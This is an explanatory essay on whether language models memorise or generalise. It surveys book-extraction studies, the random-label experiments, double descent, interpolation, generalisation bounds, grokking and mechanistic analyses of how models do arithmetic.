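Averages like these hide large differences between texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books, moving the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time. They calculated the probability that the model would write each continuation exactly, and counted a passage as extracted if this was at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books,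 in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely, and given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

Commercial models can also hold whole books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered the following shares of the same *Harry Potter* book, counting only long stretches that were nearly word for word:

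| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. A model with a low figure may also contain more of the text than the researchers recovered.

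A model's capacity is too small to store its entire training text but large enough to store thousands of frequently repeated works. *The Great Gatsby*, for example, has roughly 48,000 words, which would take up about 240,000 bits at Shieber's estimate of 5 bits a word. If the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured in small models also applies to one with 70 billion parameters, that model could store about a million books of this length, provided it stored nothing else.

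Exact matching misses near-copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which a model had effectively no chance of producing the exact continuation, but an 86% chance of producing a version within five small edits of it.

Researchers can also overestimate copying by accepting matches that are too short. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that leading models, after some further training, could reproduce up to 85–90% of certain books. Cooper, who also worked on the two book studies above, disputes this in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). The measure counts a word of the book as covered if it falls in any run of five words that also appears in the model's output, but a phrase like "two cups on the table" need not come from the book. The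 measure also pools matches from output about 100 times as long as the book.

Pooling many outputs can make coincidental matches likely. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary five-word phrase from the book has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing by coincidence in any one output. The chance that it appears at least once in 30,000 outputs, the number in Cooper's example of a typical book, is about 95%. Cooper accepts that the models also produced some runs of hundreds of words, which are real evidence of memorisation. But the experiment had no control to measure coverage for a book that was not in a model's training data.

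### Why a model that holds a book seldom quotes it

Llama 3.1 70B can write out a whole novel almost word for word. But when Aerni and colleagues made ordinary requests to its assistant version and other chat models, only about one reply in 10,000 contained 1,000 characters of existing text. These findings are compatible because a model can memorize a text and still rarely reproduce it in answering ordinary requests.

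The main difference is that tests for memorised text supply a passage's exact opening, while someone asking for a letter of complaint does not. GPT-Neo reproduced more memorised text when given a longer opening. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, found that even slightly wrong openings can spoil recall. They inserted, deleted, replaced or shuffled tokens in prompts from the Pile and scored the Pythia models' continuations from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the original. The score fell by 0.6 for memorised passages and by only 0.01 for other passages, though the latter had much lower scores to begin with.

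The share of copied text across all users therefore depends on what they ask for, as it did for the hypothetical service that received both stock and one-off questions.

### An answer made entirely of old pieces

When a model's training text is public, anyone can now check which parts of its replies appear there. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a few seconds to search all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training text for runs of words that also appear in the model's reply. It highlights the longer and rarer matches and shows the documents they appear in.

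*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates this with a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. Two consecutive runs that match training text are "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". A later run, "Her career took off when she won the 1988", ends just before the name of the Eurovision Song Contest. A biography could consist entirely of such runs without matching any one document.

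The runs do not determine how they should be joined. "Born on March 30, 1968, in" could also come before the name of another town, and the result would be false even though both parts appear in the training text. To join them correctly, the model needs some information about Dion. It may have stored the date and birthplace as facts, or memorised a longer passage and reworded parts of it, and the search gives the same result in either case.

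We can't tell from a high overlap whether a model recombined its answer from training text or derived it. Suppose a model writes out a 20-digit sum column by column, in lines such as "7 + 5 + 1 = 13, write 3, carry 1". As with Mohsenvand's table of columns, there are few possible lines, and a training text with enough school arithmetic could contain all 200 of them. Every line the model writes for any such sum would then already be in its training text. But a model that reliably picks the right line for each column is adding. The order of the lines is new, and it depends on the two numbers in the question and on each carry.

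A model could produce exactly the same page by memorising one particular sum and its working, or by stringing together likely-looking lines and getting lucky. Only testing it on more sums, chosen at random, would distinguish these possibilities.

Low overlap with the training text is also ambiguous. The word-pair program that learned from one sentence about a dog produced many new sentences without working anything out, and a model can paraphrase a memorised passage until no long run of words matches the original. Novelty counts are good evidence against the idea that models mostly paste together long passages, but they can't show whether a model selected the short pieces by following familiar word patterns or by applying a procedure to the question.

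### What access to the training text would settle

Some of these disputes continue because commercial developers keep their training text private. With access to it, researchers could count exactly how often each copied passage occurred instead of relying on web searches. They could also check whether a test question, or a very similar one, was in the training text before treating a correct answer as new. Even then, they would have to decide how similar two questions must be to count as the same.

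Finding a passage in a model's training text would not prove that the model reproduced it from memory. To test that, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues had to delete passages from the training text and train new models from scratch. Few researchers could afford to do this with the largest models.

A matching document also does not show what caused an answer, as Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn. In one of their examples, an OLMo model correctly solved a mathematics competition problem. One step of its solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appears word for word in the training text. The model may have recalled the number 210 or worked it out, and it also had to recognise that the problem needed this calculation.

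## Interpolation, exact fitting and generalisation

A courier charges £3 for a 1 kg parcel and £7 for a 3 kg parcel. Someone who knows only these two prices can draw a straight line through them, price = 2*x* + 1, where *x* is the weight in kilograms. The line gives a price for every other weight, such as £6.20 for 2.6 kg, so it can be used to answer infinitely many questions. So can a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the answer of the closest known example. It gives £3 for any parcel under 2 kg and £7 for any over 2 kg.

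Both rules match the two known prices, and both can work from the same four stored numbers. The known prices don't settle which rule is right about a 2.6 kg parcel, because that depends on how the courier charges. The line is right if the price rises steadily with weight, and copying is right if there are two price bands that meet at 2 kg.

"Interpolation" can mean two things here. One is exact fitting, which means reproducing every training example without error, as both rules do. The other, everyday sense is predicting between the training points. Predicting the price for 2.6 kg is interpolation in this sense because that weight lies between the training points, while predicting the price for 10 kg is extrapolation. The two are independent. For example, a line that passes near twenty points without touching any doesn't fit them exactly, but it can still predict between them.

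The line's answer is a combination of the two training prices both inside and outside the range. For 2.6 kg it is 20% of £3 plus 80% of £7, so someone who holds the recombination view might say it is made of training answers. For 10 kg it is 4.5 × £7 − 3.5 × £3 = £21. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so whether a question falls inside the range doesn't tell us how a rule produced the answer.

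### Networks that can store all their examples

Statisticians traditionally expected a model flexible enough to fit any data to overfit, meaning that it would fit chance details in its examples along with the pattern and so do badly on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this expectation fails for neural networks. They trained a network with 1.6 million parameters on 50,000 images from CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. They used the true labels first, and then trained the same kind of network on labels chosen at random.

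| Labels used in training | Correct on training photographs | Correct on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The random labels had no pattern to learn, so the network did no better on new photographs than guessing among ten categories. It still stored all 50,000 labels, with the same training settings and only somewhat more training time. Another network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The networks even fitted labels on images made of random pixels. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, but accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

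Storing this many labels doesn't require an especially large network. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues describe one with 2*n* + *d* parameters that can fit any labels on *n* examples, each a list of *d* numbers. The first *d* parameters combine each example's numbers into a single number, which places the examples along a line. Plotted against position on this line, the network's output is a graph made of straight segments. Each example adds two parameters, one for where the graph may bend and one for how sharply, which let the graph pass through the right label at every example. For the CIFAR10 training set, *n* is 50,000 and *d* is 3,072, so about 103,000 parameters are enough.

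The experiment counts against one possible defence of the older theory, which was that training can reach only a small, simple part of what a network could in principle compute. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that if training could reach only a few simple models, none of them would have fitted 50,000 random labels. The good results also did not depend on regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated fits. The network that scored 85.75% in the table was trained without the main ones, and adding them raised the figure to about 89%.

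Later work found that even networks trained on random labels do more than memorise them. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks trained first on random labels and then on new photographs sometimes learned the second task faster, because they had picked up something about the photographs themselves. Under other conditions, the first round of training was harmful because the network's later layers had become too specialised.

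A network that can memorise its whole training set doesn't necessarily answer new questions from memory. The same network can merely memorise or also generalise, depending on whether the labels have a pattern.

Most of this evidence is about classifying images, and language models don't fit their training text exactly. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical training loss of about 2.9 bits per token. That corresponds to a probability of about 13% for the token that came next, whereas a model that had stored the whole text would give that token nearly 100%. Language models come close to an exact fit only on some passages, such as the novels researchers have extracted from them.

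### Why more parameters can help

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. Belkin's group trained neural networks and other learning methods at a range of sizes, as Sterkenburg and colleagues recount. As size increased, error on new data first fell and then rose, as expected from textbooks, and it was high around the size at which the model could just fit every training example. At larger sizes it fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

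A simple case has an exact solution. Suppose there are *n* training examples, each with *p* inputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and the model has to learn the *p* weights. When *p* is larger than *n*, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples exactly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues point out that the usual training method, in a linear model like this one, settles on the set with the smallest sum of squares. On average, the noise in the training labels then adds the following to the squared error on new data, as a multiple of the noise variance:

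*p* / (*n* − *p* − 1) if *p* < *n* − 1

*n* / (*p* − *n* − 1) if *p* > *n* + 1

| Weights to learn from 100 examples | Added error, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With 100 weights and 100 examples, only one set of weights fits exactly, and noise in the labels can force those weights to extreme values. With 1,000 weights, many sets fit exactly, including some with small weights. The model still reproduces every noisy label, but this hardly affects its other predictions.

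The table leaves out the other source of error, the part of the true relation that the model misses. If all 1,000 inputs matter equally, a fit to 100 examples recovers only about a tenth of the relation's strength. A large model can predict well only if a few inputs carry most of the pattern and many weak ones absorb the noise.

Double descent now looks less novel and less general than it did in 2019. Other researchers found similar curves published decades earlier. Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for several of Belkin's methods, the second descent comes from how one measures a model's size. If one counts the effective number of parameters, the curve has the textbook shape. But Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this criticism doesn't cover deep neural networks.

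### Memorising errors and exceptions

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy examples exactly without losing accuracy elsewhere. Suppose the courier's price really is 2*x* + 1, and a clerk has receipts for 1,000 parcels weighing up to 10 kg, a tenth of them misprinted. The clerk uses the formula unless a parcel is within a hundredth of a gram of a weight on a receipt, in which case the clerk charges the price on that receipt. This rule reproduces all 1,000 receipts, including the misprints. But the exceptions cover at most 20 grams of the 10,000-gram range, and a tenth of those are wrong, so a parcel of random weight has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting a wrong price. A nearest-neighbour rule would copy each misprint to all the weights closest to it, and so give wrong prices for roughly a tenth of the range.

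Bartlett and colleagues found the same structure in models simple enough to analyse mathematically. In Sterkenburg and colleagues' summary, the learned function is the sum of a simple part that predicts and a "spiky" part that fits the remaining details of the training examples. The blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* applies this picture to language models. When researchers changed the logic of a well-known brainteaser but kept its wording similar, models often gave the memorised answer to the original. This failure may affect only questions that sound like the brainteaser.

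Memorising can also improve a model's answers. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2019 that when many kinds of example are rare, a learner has to memorise some of them to get the best results. Suppose a collection of 10,000 animal photographs contains only one penguin, labelled "bird". The penguin looks so unlike the other birds that the label might be a mistake, but a learner that ignored it would get other penguins wrong.

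Such caution causes more errors when rare kinds make up more of the photographs. If 500 kinds of animal appear exactly twice in the collection, the Good–Turing estimate is that 2 × 500/10,000, or 10%, of new photographs will show a kind the learner has seen only once. The learner could therefore get up to an additional 10% of new photographs wrong by ignoring its single examples. If it memorises them all, it also memorises any mislabelled ones, because it can't tell a unique mistake from the only example of a rare kind.

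Storing the one penguin is useful because the learner can apply its label to other penguins, but only if it recognises them as similar. The answer "bird" for a new penguin then combines a copied label with a learned judgement of similarity. So a model that has memorised an example may also use it to answer new questions.

### Why the simple fit should be the right one

None of this explains why the exact fit that training finds should generalise well. The usual explanation is that training favours simple functions. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes some of the evidence. Randomly chosen parameters are much more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one. Models also tend to learn patterns shared by many examples faster than peculiarities of individual ones, because every example that follows a pattern pushes the parameters in the same direction.

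Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may have this preference, but deny that calling it "simplicity" explains why it works. In the older theory, simplicity is a property of a *collection* of possible models, and a theorem shows that if the collection is limited enough, training error is a reliable guide to error on new data. The newer explanations call an individual function simple, and no comparable theorem connects that kind of simplicity to low error on new data. Whether a function is simple also depends on the language used to describe it. The courier's price bands take a few words to state in English, but require a long formula when written using only powers of *x*.

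The preference for simplicity might work because the world has simple laws, or because people collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss both ideas. The second explanation is plausible for addition, since the sums in a training text come from people and machines that follow a short procedure, and a learner that favours short procedures has a good chance of finding it. The preference does not help with arbitrary facts.

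### Between the training points

When an example consists of many numbers, "between" needs a definition. The usual definition uses the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For points on a line, the hull is the stretch from the lowest to the highest, and for points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) counts a prediction as interpolation if the new point lies in the hull and as extrapolation otherwise.

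They were attacking the belief that neural networks succeed because they interpolate. By this definition networks almost never do. An older theorem gives the number of training points needed when all points come evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point is almost certain to fall inside the hull if there are more than

2^(*d*/2) / *d*

training points, and almost certain to fall outside if there are fewer. For 100 dimensions this comes to about 10¹³ points. For a CIFAR10 photograph, with 3,072 numbers, it comes to about 10⁴⁵⁹. (The theorem describes a limit, so these figures are rough, and photographs don't fill a ball evenly.)

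High-dimensional shapes have most of their volume near the surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) pointed out. The outermost 1% of the radius contains about 2% of the area of a flat disc, but about 63% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. Most new points therefore fall near the edge, where the convex hull of a limited sample doesn't reach.

Interpolation can require exponentially many data points even when the data vary in only a few ways, as real photographs may. Balestriero and colleagues found this in tests on artificial data. When the points lay along a single curve that wound through many dimensions, the number of points needed grew exponentially with the number of dimensions, even though a single coordinate could specify a position on the curve. It stopped growing only when the data lay in a flat region of four dimensions.

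The definition is even less helpful for text. A computer can store each text as a list of zeros and ones, padded to a standard length. A weighted average of such lists has a 1 in a given position only if every list with a positive weight has a 1 there, and likewise for 0. So no list is a weighted average of other lists. With this encoding, every prompt that isn't already in the training text lies outside the hull. For example, "What is the capital of Mongolia?" would count as extrapolation if the training text had the question only without its question mark.

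### The hull in a learned representation

The usual reply is that the hull that matters is the one around the network's representations, not the raw inputs. A representation is the internal list of numbers a network converts an input into, and similar inputs may have representations that are close together even if their pixels or characters aren't. For example, suppose a network has to add two 20-digit numbers that never appeared together in its training text. If it represents them as columns of digits, every possible column has appeared there before.

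Balestriero and colleagues tested this reply with a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which represents each image by 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random and, using only those, checked how many test images lay in the convex hull of the training images.

| Numbers kept from the representation | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
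| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

A point outside the hull on a few of the numbers is also outside it on all 512, so the shares for the full representation can't be higher than these. *Over-parameterization* (2022) similarly found that test images lay outside the hull in representations of 64 numbers, though the extrapolation was limited.

These results refute the reply if every number in the representation matters equally. But a network's answer to a given question may depend on only a few combinations of those numbers, and new inputs may lie between old ones when measured by those combinations. To find out, researchers would need to know what the network computes. Balestriero and colleagues draw the more modest conclusion that a point's position relative to the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will get it right.

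We also can't reliably tell where an answer came from by checking whether the input lies inside the convex hull of the training data. New photographs almost always fall outside the hull, yet a nearest-neighbour rule classifies them by copying the label of the closest training photograph. We therefore can't infer from "interpolation" that a language model merely blended its training answers, or from "extrapolation" that it worked something out.

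### A guarantee from a short description

Learning theorists have a rigorous relative of the counting argument, which counts possible models instead of possible answers. Suppose a model can be described in *B* bits, using a code chosen before anyone looks at the training data, and its training error is its share of wrong answers on *n* independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new examples from the same source exceeds its training error by no more than

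√((*B* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For a single model fixed in advance, the probability that its performance on *n* examples exceeds its true average performance by at least ε is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). At most 2ᴮ models have descriptions of *B* bits, so the probability that *any* of them exceeds its true average by that much is at most 2ᴮ × e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. The bound covers all the models at once, so it also covers whichever one training produces.

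For a model of a million bits, a hundred million examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.06. A model that is wrong on 2% of its training examples would then be wrong on at most about 8% of new ones.

The limit on storing arbitrary facts gives the same margin. By the formula 1 − h(*e*) = *B*/*N*, a million bits used perfectly would give 55.9% accuracy on a hundred million arbitrary yes-or-no questions, 5.9 percentage points better than guessing. In effect, the guarantee allows for the model having used all its bits to inflate its training score. If its training score is higher than that could explain, the model must have found a pattern that also holds for new examples.

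The formula also distinguishes between the two networks in the random-label experiment. Random labels for 50,000 photographs contain about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them can't normally have a shorter description. The margin is then 1.07, which theorists call vacuous because no error rate can be higher than 1. A network trained on true labels might have a much shorter description, but that description would have to fit into about 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, to guarantee a margin of 15 percentage points.

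The theorem holds for any data, but it is useful only if a model that fits the data is also compressible. The theorem doesn't ensure that such a model exists, and Sterkenburg and colleagues see this as the remaining assumption.

### Versions for language models

This theorem is hard to apply to language models. They have billions of parameters, the tokens in a text depend on one another, and the usual measure of error, bits per token, has no upper limit. A model that gives the true next token zero probability has infinite loss.

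*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), gave the first guarantee for a large language model that was better than guessing. They counted whole documents as the independent examples. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of *V* tokens, which they gave a small weight α. The loss on any token is then at most log₂(*V*/α) bits, or about 22 bits with 50,000 tokens and a weight of 1%. They also trained the model in a restricted form that needs very few bits to describe.

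Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues compressed a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and could guarantee that its loss on new documents was at most 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for guessing evenly among all tokens. The uncompressed model predicted new text far better, at 4.35 bits, but its guarantee was 70.76, which is useless because guessing does better. The researchers call their results mathematical proof that language models can generalise beyond their training samples. The proof is sound, but nobody would want to use the compressed model it covers, which often wrote ungrammatical text.

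There are far more tokens than documents, so counting tokens would give a much stronger guarantee if they were independent. They aren't, but Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, derive a guarantee that allows for the dependence. At each position, they compare the model's loss on the actual next token with its average loss if the source drew that token again after the same preceding text. Given that text, the difference is zero on average. Similarly, a gambler betting on a fair coin can base each stake on all the earlier results, but the average winnings per toss still tend to zero. The running total in such a process is called a martingale. Azuma's inequality limits how far the average difference is likely to be from zero, as Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent examples is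 likely to be from its expected value.

This method works for models that people actually run, once they are compressed to about 2 bits per parameter, and for a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. It guarantees a loss of at most 4.28 bits per token for LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and at most 6.39 for the version with 70 billion. Random guessing gives 14.97. The larger model predicts text better, but its guarantee is weaker because its description is longer.

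The method covers only contexts in the training text, with the next token drawn again from the source that produced the text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues point out that there are often many reasonable next words, so the new word may differ from the original. That is a fair defence for ordinary prose. After a sum and an equals sign, however, a competent source would write the same digits again, so a model that had memorised them would predict them perfectly. The method also doesn't cover sums that aren't in the training text.

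Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues tightened the guarantee by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. They assumed about 20 training tokens per parameter, which makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. In a typical case, the loss could then exceed the training loss of 2.9 bits by at most about 2.6 bits. They also used the fall in a model's loss during training to estimate how much information it absorbs. If the model predicts a text badly when first trained on it but would predict it well at the end of training, it has learned something from that text. In the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the amount of text, so a hundred times as much text would add only about ten times as much information.

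If that trend continues, larger models hold less information per token of training text. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that memorisation of particular passages falls once a model's capacity is full. But Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues can't say why the training loss falls as it does, and for the sizes they tested, counting parameters still gave a better guarantee. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) tries a different measure of complexity, the number of internal features a model uses. Its guarantees beat guessing by a smaller margin than those for LLaMA2. For Gemma-2B, the guarantee is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing.

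### What an average can hide

All these guarantees concern averages over the source of the training data. A model whose error rate is at most 6% could still get every question of some kind wrong, as long as that kind makes up no more than 6% of the total. Sums of two 20-digit numbers make up far less of ordinary text than that. The theorem also doesn't apply to a test made of such sums picked at random, because they come from a different source than the training text.

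In *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb", which follow two rules: there are as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. When given openings that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa", the models still balanced the letters 43.7% of the time on average. The researchers also trained one model with extra examples that encouraged balancing and another with examples that discouraged it. All three kinds of model had the same, minimal average loss on ordinary test strings, but they behaved very differently on the broken ones.

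Even a perfect score on the training distribution would therefore not have shown which rule a model had learned, because the rules give different answers only on inputs that never occur in that distribution.

### From "not stored" to "understood"

People who use the counting argument often add that a model which hasn't stored its answers must understand the subject. The guarantees support part of this claim. A model that predicts far more text than it could store must have found regularities in that text, and these regularities hold for new text from the same source.

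But a regularity can be very shallow. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues also calculated their guarantee for simple tables. It is 11.3 bits per token for a table that records only how often each token occurs, and 10.5 for one that also takes the previous token into account. Both are much better than the 15.62 for guessing. The second table is a larger version of the program that learned word pairs from one sentence about a dog. It understands nothing, but it provably generalises by the same theorem as GPT-2.

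The researchers then let both kinds of predictor look further back.

| Previous tokens used | Guarantee for a table (bits) | Guarantee for GPT-2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 7.9 |
| 1,024 | – | 7.6 |

The table needs a separate entry for every sequence in its training data, so its description soon becomes too long for the guarantee to be useful. GPT-2 makes better use of the longer context without a comparable increase in size. This is good evidence against GPT-2 storing a list of continuations, and favours a more compact method. The figures don't identify the method, which could be a procedure like column addition or a large set of rough associations.

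In a related experiment, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas and, separately, on random sequences of the same numbers. They stored the trained parameters with less and less precision. The models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences much sooner than the patterned ones, as one would expect if rules need less storage than arbitrary facts.

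Storing answers also does not rule out understanding. A person who knows the multiplication table by heart may understand multiplication too, and the clerk who kept every receipt still priced new parcels with the right formula. Whether a model's method counts as understanding depends on what the method is and which new questions it answers correctly.

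## What the network computes when it answers

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a model's parameters which steps it performs to answer a question. This is difficult because the parameters are unlabeled and there may be billions of them. Researchers often study arithmetic because they can check every answer and, if the numbers are small, list every question.

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes the information at that token with thousands of simple units called neurons. A neuron responds strongly to some inputs and weakly to others, and its response raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens, directly or through later layers.

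### From stored answers to rotation

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 50 = 37 because 150 is 37 more than 113.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic modulo 97. They replaced each number with an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations it appeared in. In their best-known run, the network saw half of the 9,312 possible divisions. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000. At 10,000 steps, it would have seemed able only to memorise. It took close to a million steps to master the other half. The researchers called this late generalisation "grokking".

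On some tables, the network never generalised in the time allowed. For the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, it failed even when it trained on 95% of the table. Having less data also slowed generalisation. On a table of permutations, when the network trained on between 25% and 30% of the entries, removing another 1% made it take 40–50% longer to generalise.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums with a modulus of 113 and held out the other 70%. The trained network adds by rotation:

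1. It places each number on a circle. If *n* sits *n*/113 of the way round, 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°.
2. It combines the two angles. They add up to 477.9°, which is one full turn and 117.9°. The network holds the sine and cosine of each angle, so it gets the combined angle from products, using cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching formula for the sine.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the combined one. The number 37 is at 117.9°, so the difference is zero and the cosine is 1, the highest possible score.

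*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the method is imprecise with only one circle because neighbouring numbers score nearly as high. Here 38 would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart respectively. Each step is 1/113 of a turn. If the five cosines count equally, 37 is the only number that scores 5, and 38 scores about −2.

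Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Performance fell when they removed any of the five frequencies (one for each circle) and improved slightly when they removed everything except these five.

They also followed both methods through training. They measured how much the network relied on stored answers by removing the five frequencies and checking how well it still did on the training sums, and measured the rotation method by keeping only those frequencies. For the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, the network memorised answers. From then until about epoch 9,400, it gradually came to rely on rotation for the training sums, but still did poorly on the held-out sums. Over the next 4,600 epochs, the memorised part faded and accuracy on the held-out sums rose to nearly 100%. This sudden improvement came after the network had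 already learned the general method. In the middle of training, the network could produce a single correct answer partly by recalling it and partly by calculating it.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training. The rotation method needs smaller parameters than the stored answers do, so weight decay favours it. The networks in their experiments didn't generalise without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, so it can't always be necessary.

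The network has about 226,000 parameters. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could have stored all 12,769 answers about nine times over, so the counting argument couldn't have shown that it computes any of them.

This procedure doesn't have unbounded use either, since it covers only 12,769 questions. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, object to calling it an algorithm. They describe it as a numerical approximation that depends on the trained parameters and doesn't carry over to another modulus, whereas a symbolic version of the same equations would. Their objection is reasonable if "algorithm" means a rule that works for any modulus, but it doesn't mean the network copied the held-out answers from its training data.

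Other networks learn different methods for the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* recounts that researchers named the rotation method the "clock", found another they called the "pizza", and showed that one network can contain several methods at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies these methods. Periodic structure appears again in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), where small models trained on modular addition and subtraction in artificial languages could still do the task when the researchers kept only the average of the MLP's activity and five of its periodic components.

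*Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking outside such tables, for images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required an unusual training setup.

### When the answers are random

Maltoni and Ferrara trained a transformer with 701,000 parameters to add two seven-digit binary numbers. They used 12,288 of the 16,384 possible sums for training and held out the rest. The model learned to add in fewer than 50 epochs. Throughout training, it did almost equally well on the training and held-out sums, so there was no grokking.

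They then kept the same questions but replaced every answer with eight random binary digits. No rule connected the questions to the answers any more, so the model could only memorise. After 1,000 epochs it reproduced 87.8% of the training answers but never improved on the held-out questions.

The random answers contain about 98,000 bits, and a model of this size could hold about 2.5 million at 3.6 bits per parameter, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the difference. For this model, learning to add was much quicker than memorising random answers. The gap varies by network and task. The image classifiers that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained needed only somewhat longer to fit random labels than true ones.

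In a further test of how the network adds, Maltoni and Ferrara held out of training the block of sums in which both numbers were between 32 and 95. Accuracy on these sums was 93.7%, compared with 100% when the held-out sums were chosen at random. When they held out an equally large group of sums with similar binary digits, accuracy stayed at 100%.

The researchers conclude that the model converts the digits of each number into something like a size, estimates the total from the two sizes, and converts that total back into digits. They call this regression. If the model had added column by column, a gap in the middle of the number range should have made little difference, because the other sums contain the same columns. Although regression is approximate, the model still got most of the sums in the gap right.

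### One sum in a large model

Models trained on general text also have to deal with everything else that people write about. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, handled several tasks, including the sum 36 + 59. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute whose active components, called features, were easier to label. They identified which features contributed to the answer, then checked the result by changing activity in the original model.

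Researchers found that the model adds the two numbers along two parallel paths. One estimates the total, here at around 92. The other handles the last digits, and includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and favours answers that end in 5. If the first path narrows the total to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, the only one ending in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

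In the column method, 6 + 9 = 15, so you write down the 5 and carry the 1. Haiku's method uses an estimate instead of a carry to place the total in the nineties rather than the eighties. A model that adds this way would sometimes be off by exactly ten, when its estimate was poor but its last digit was right.

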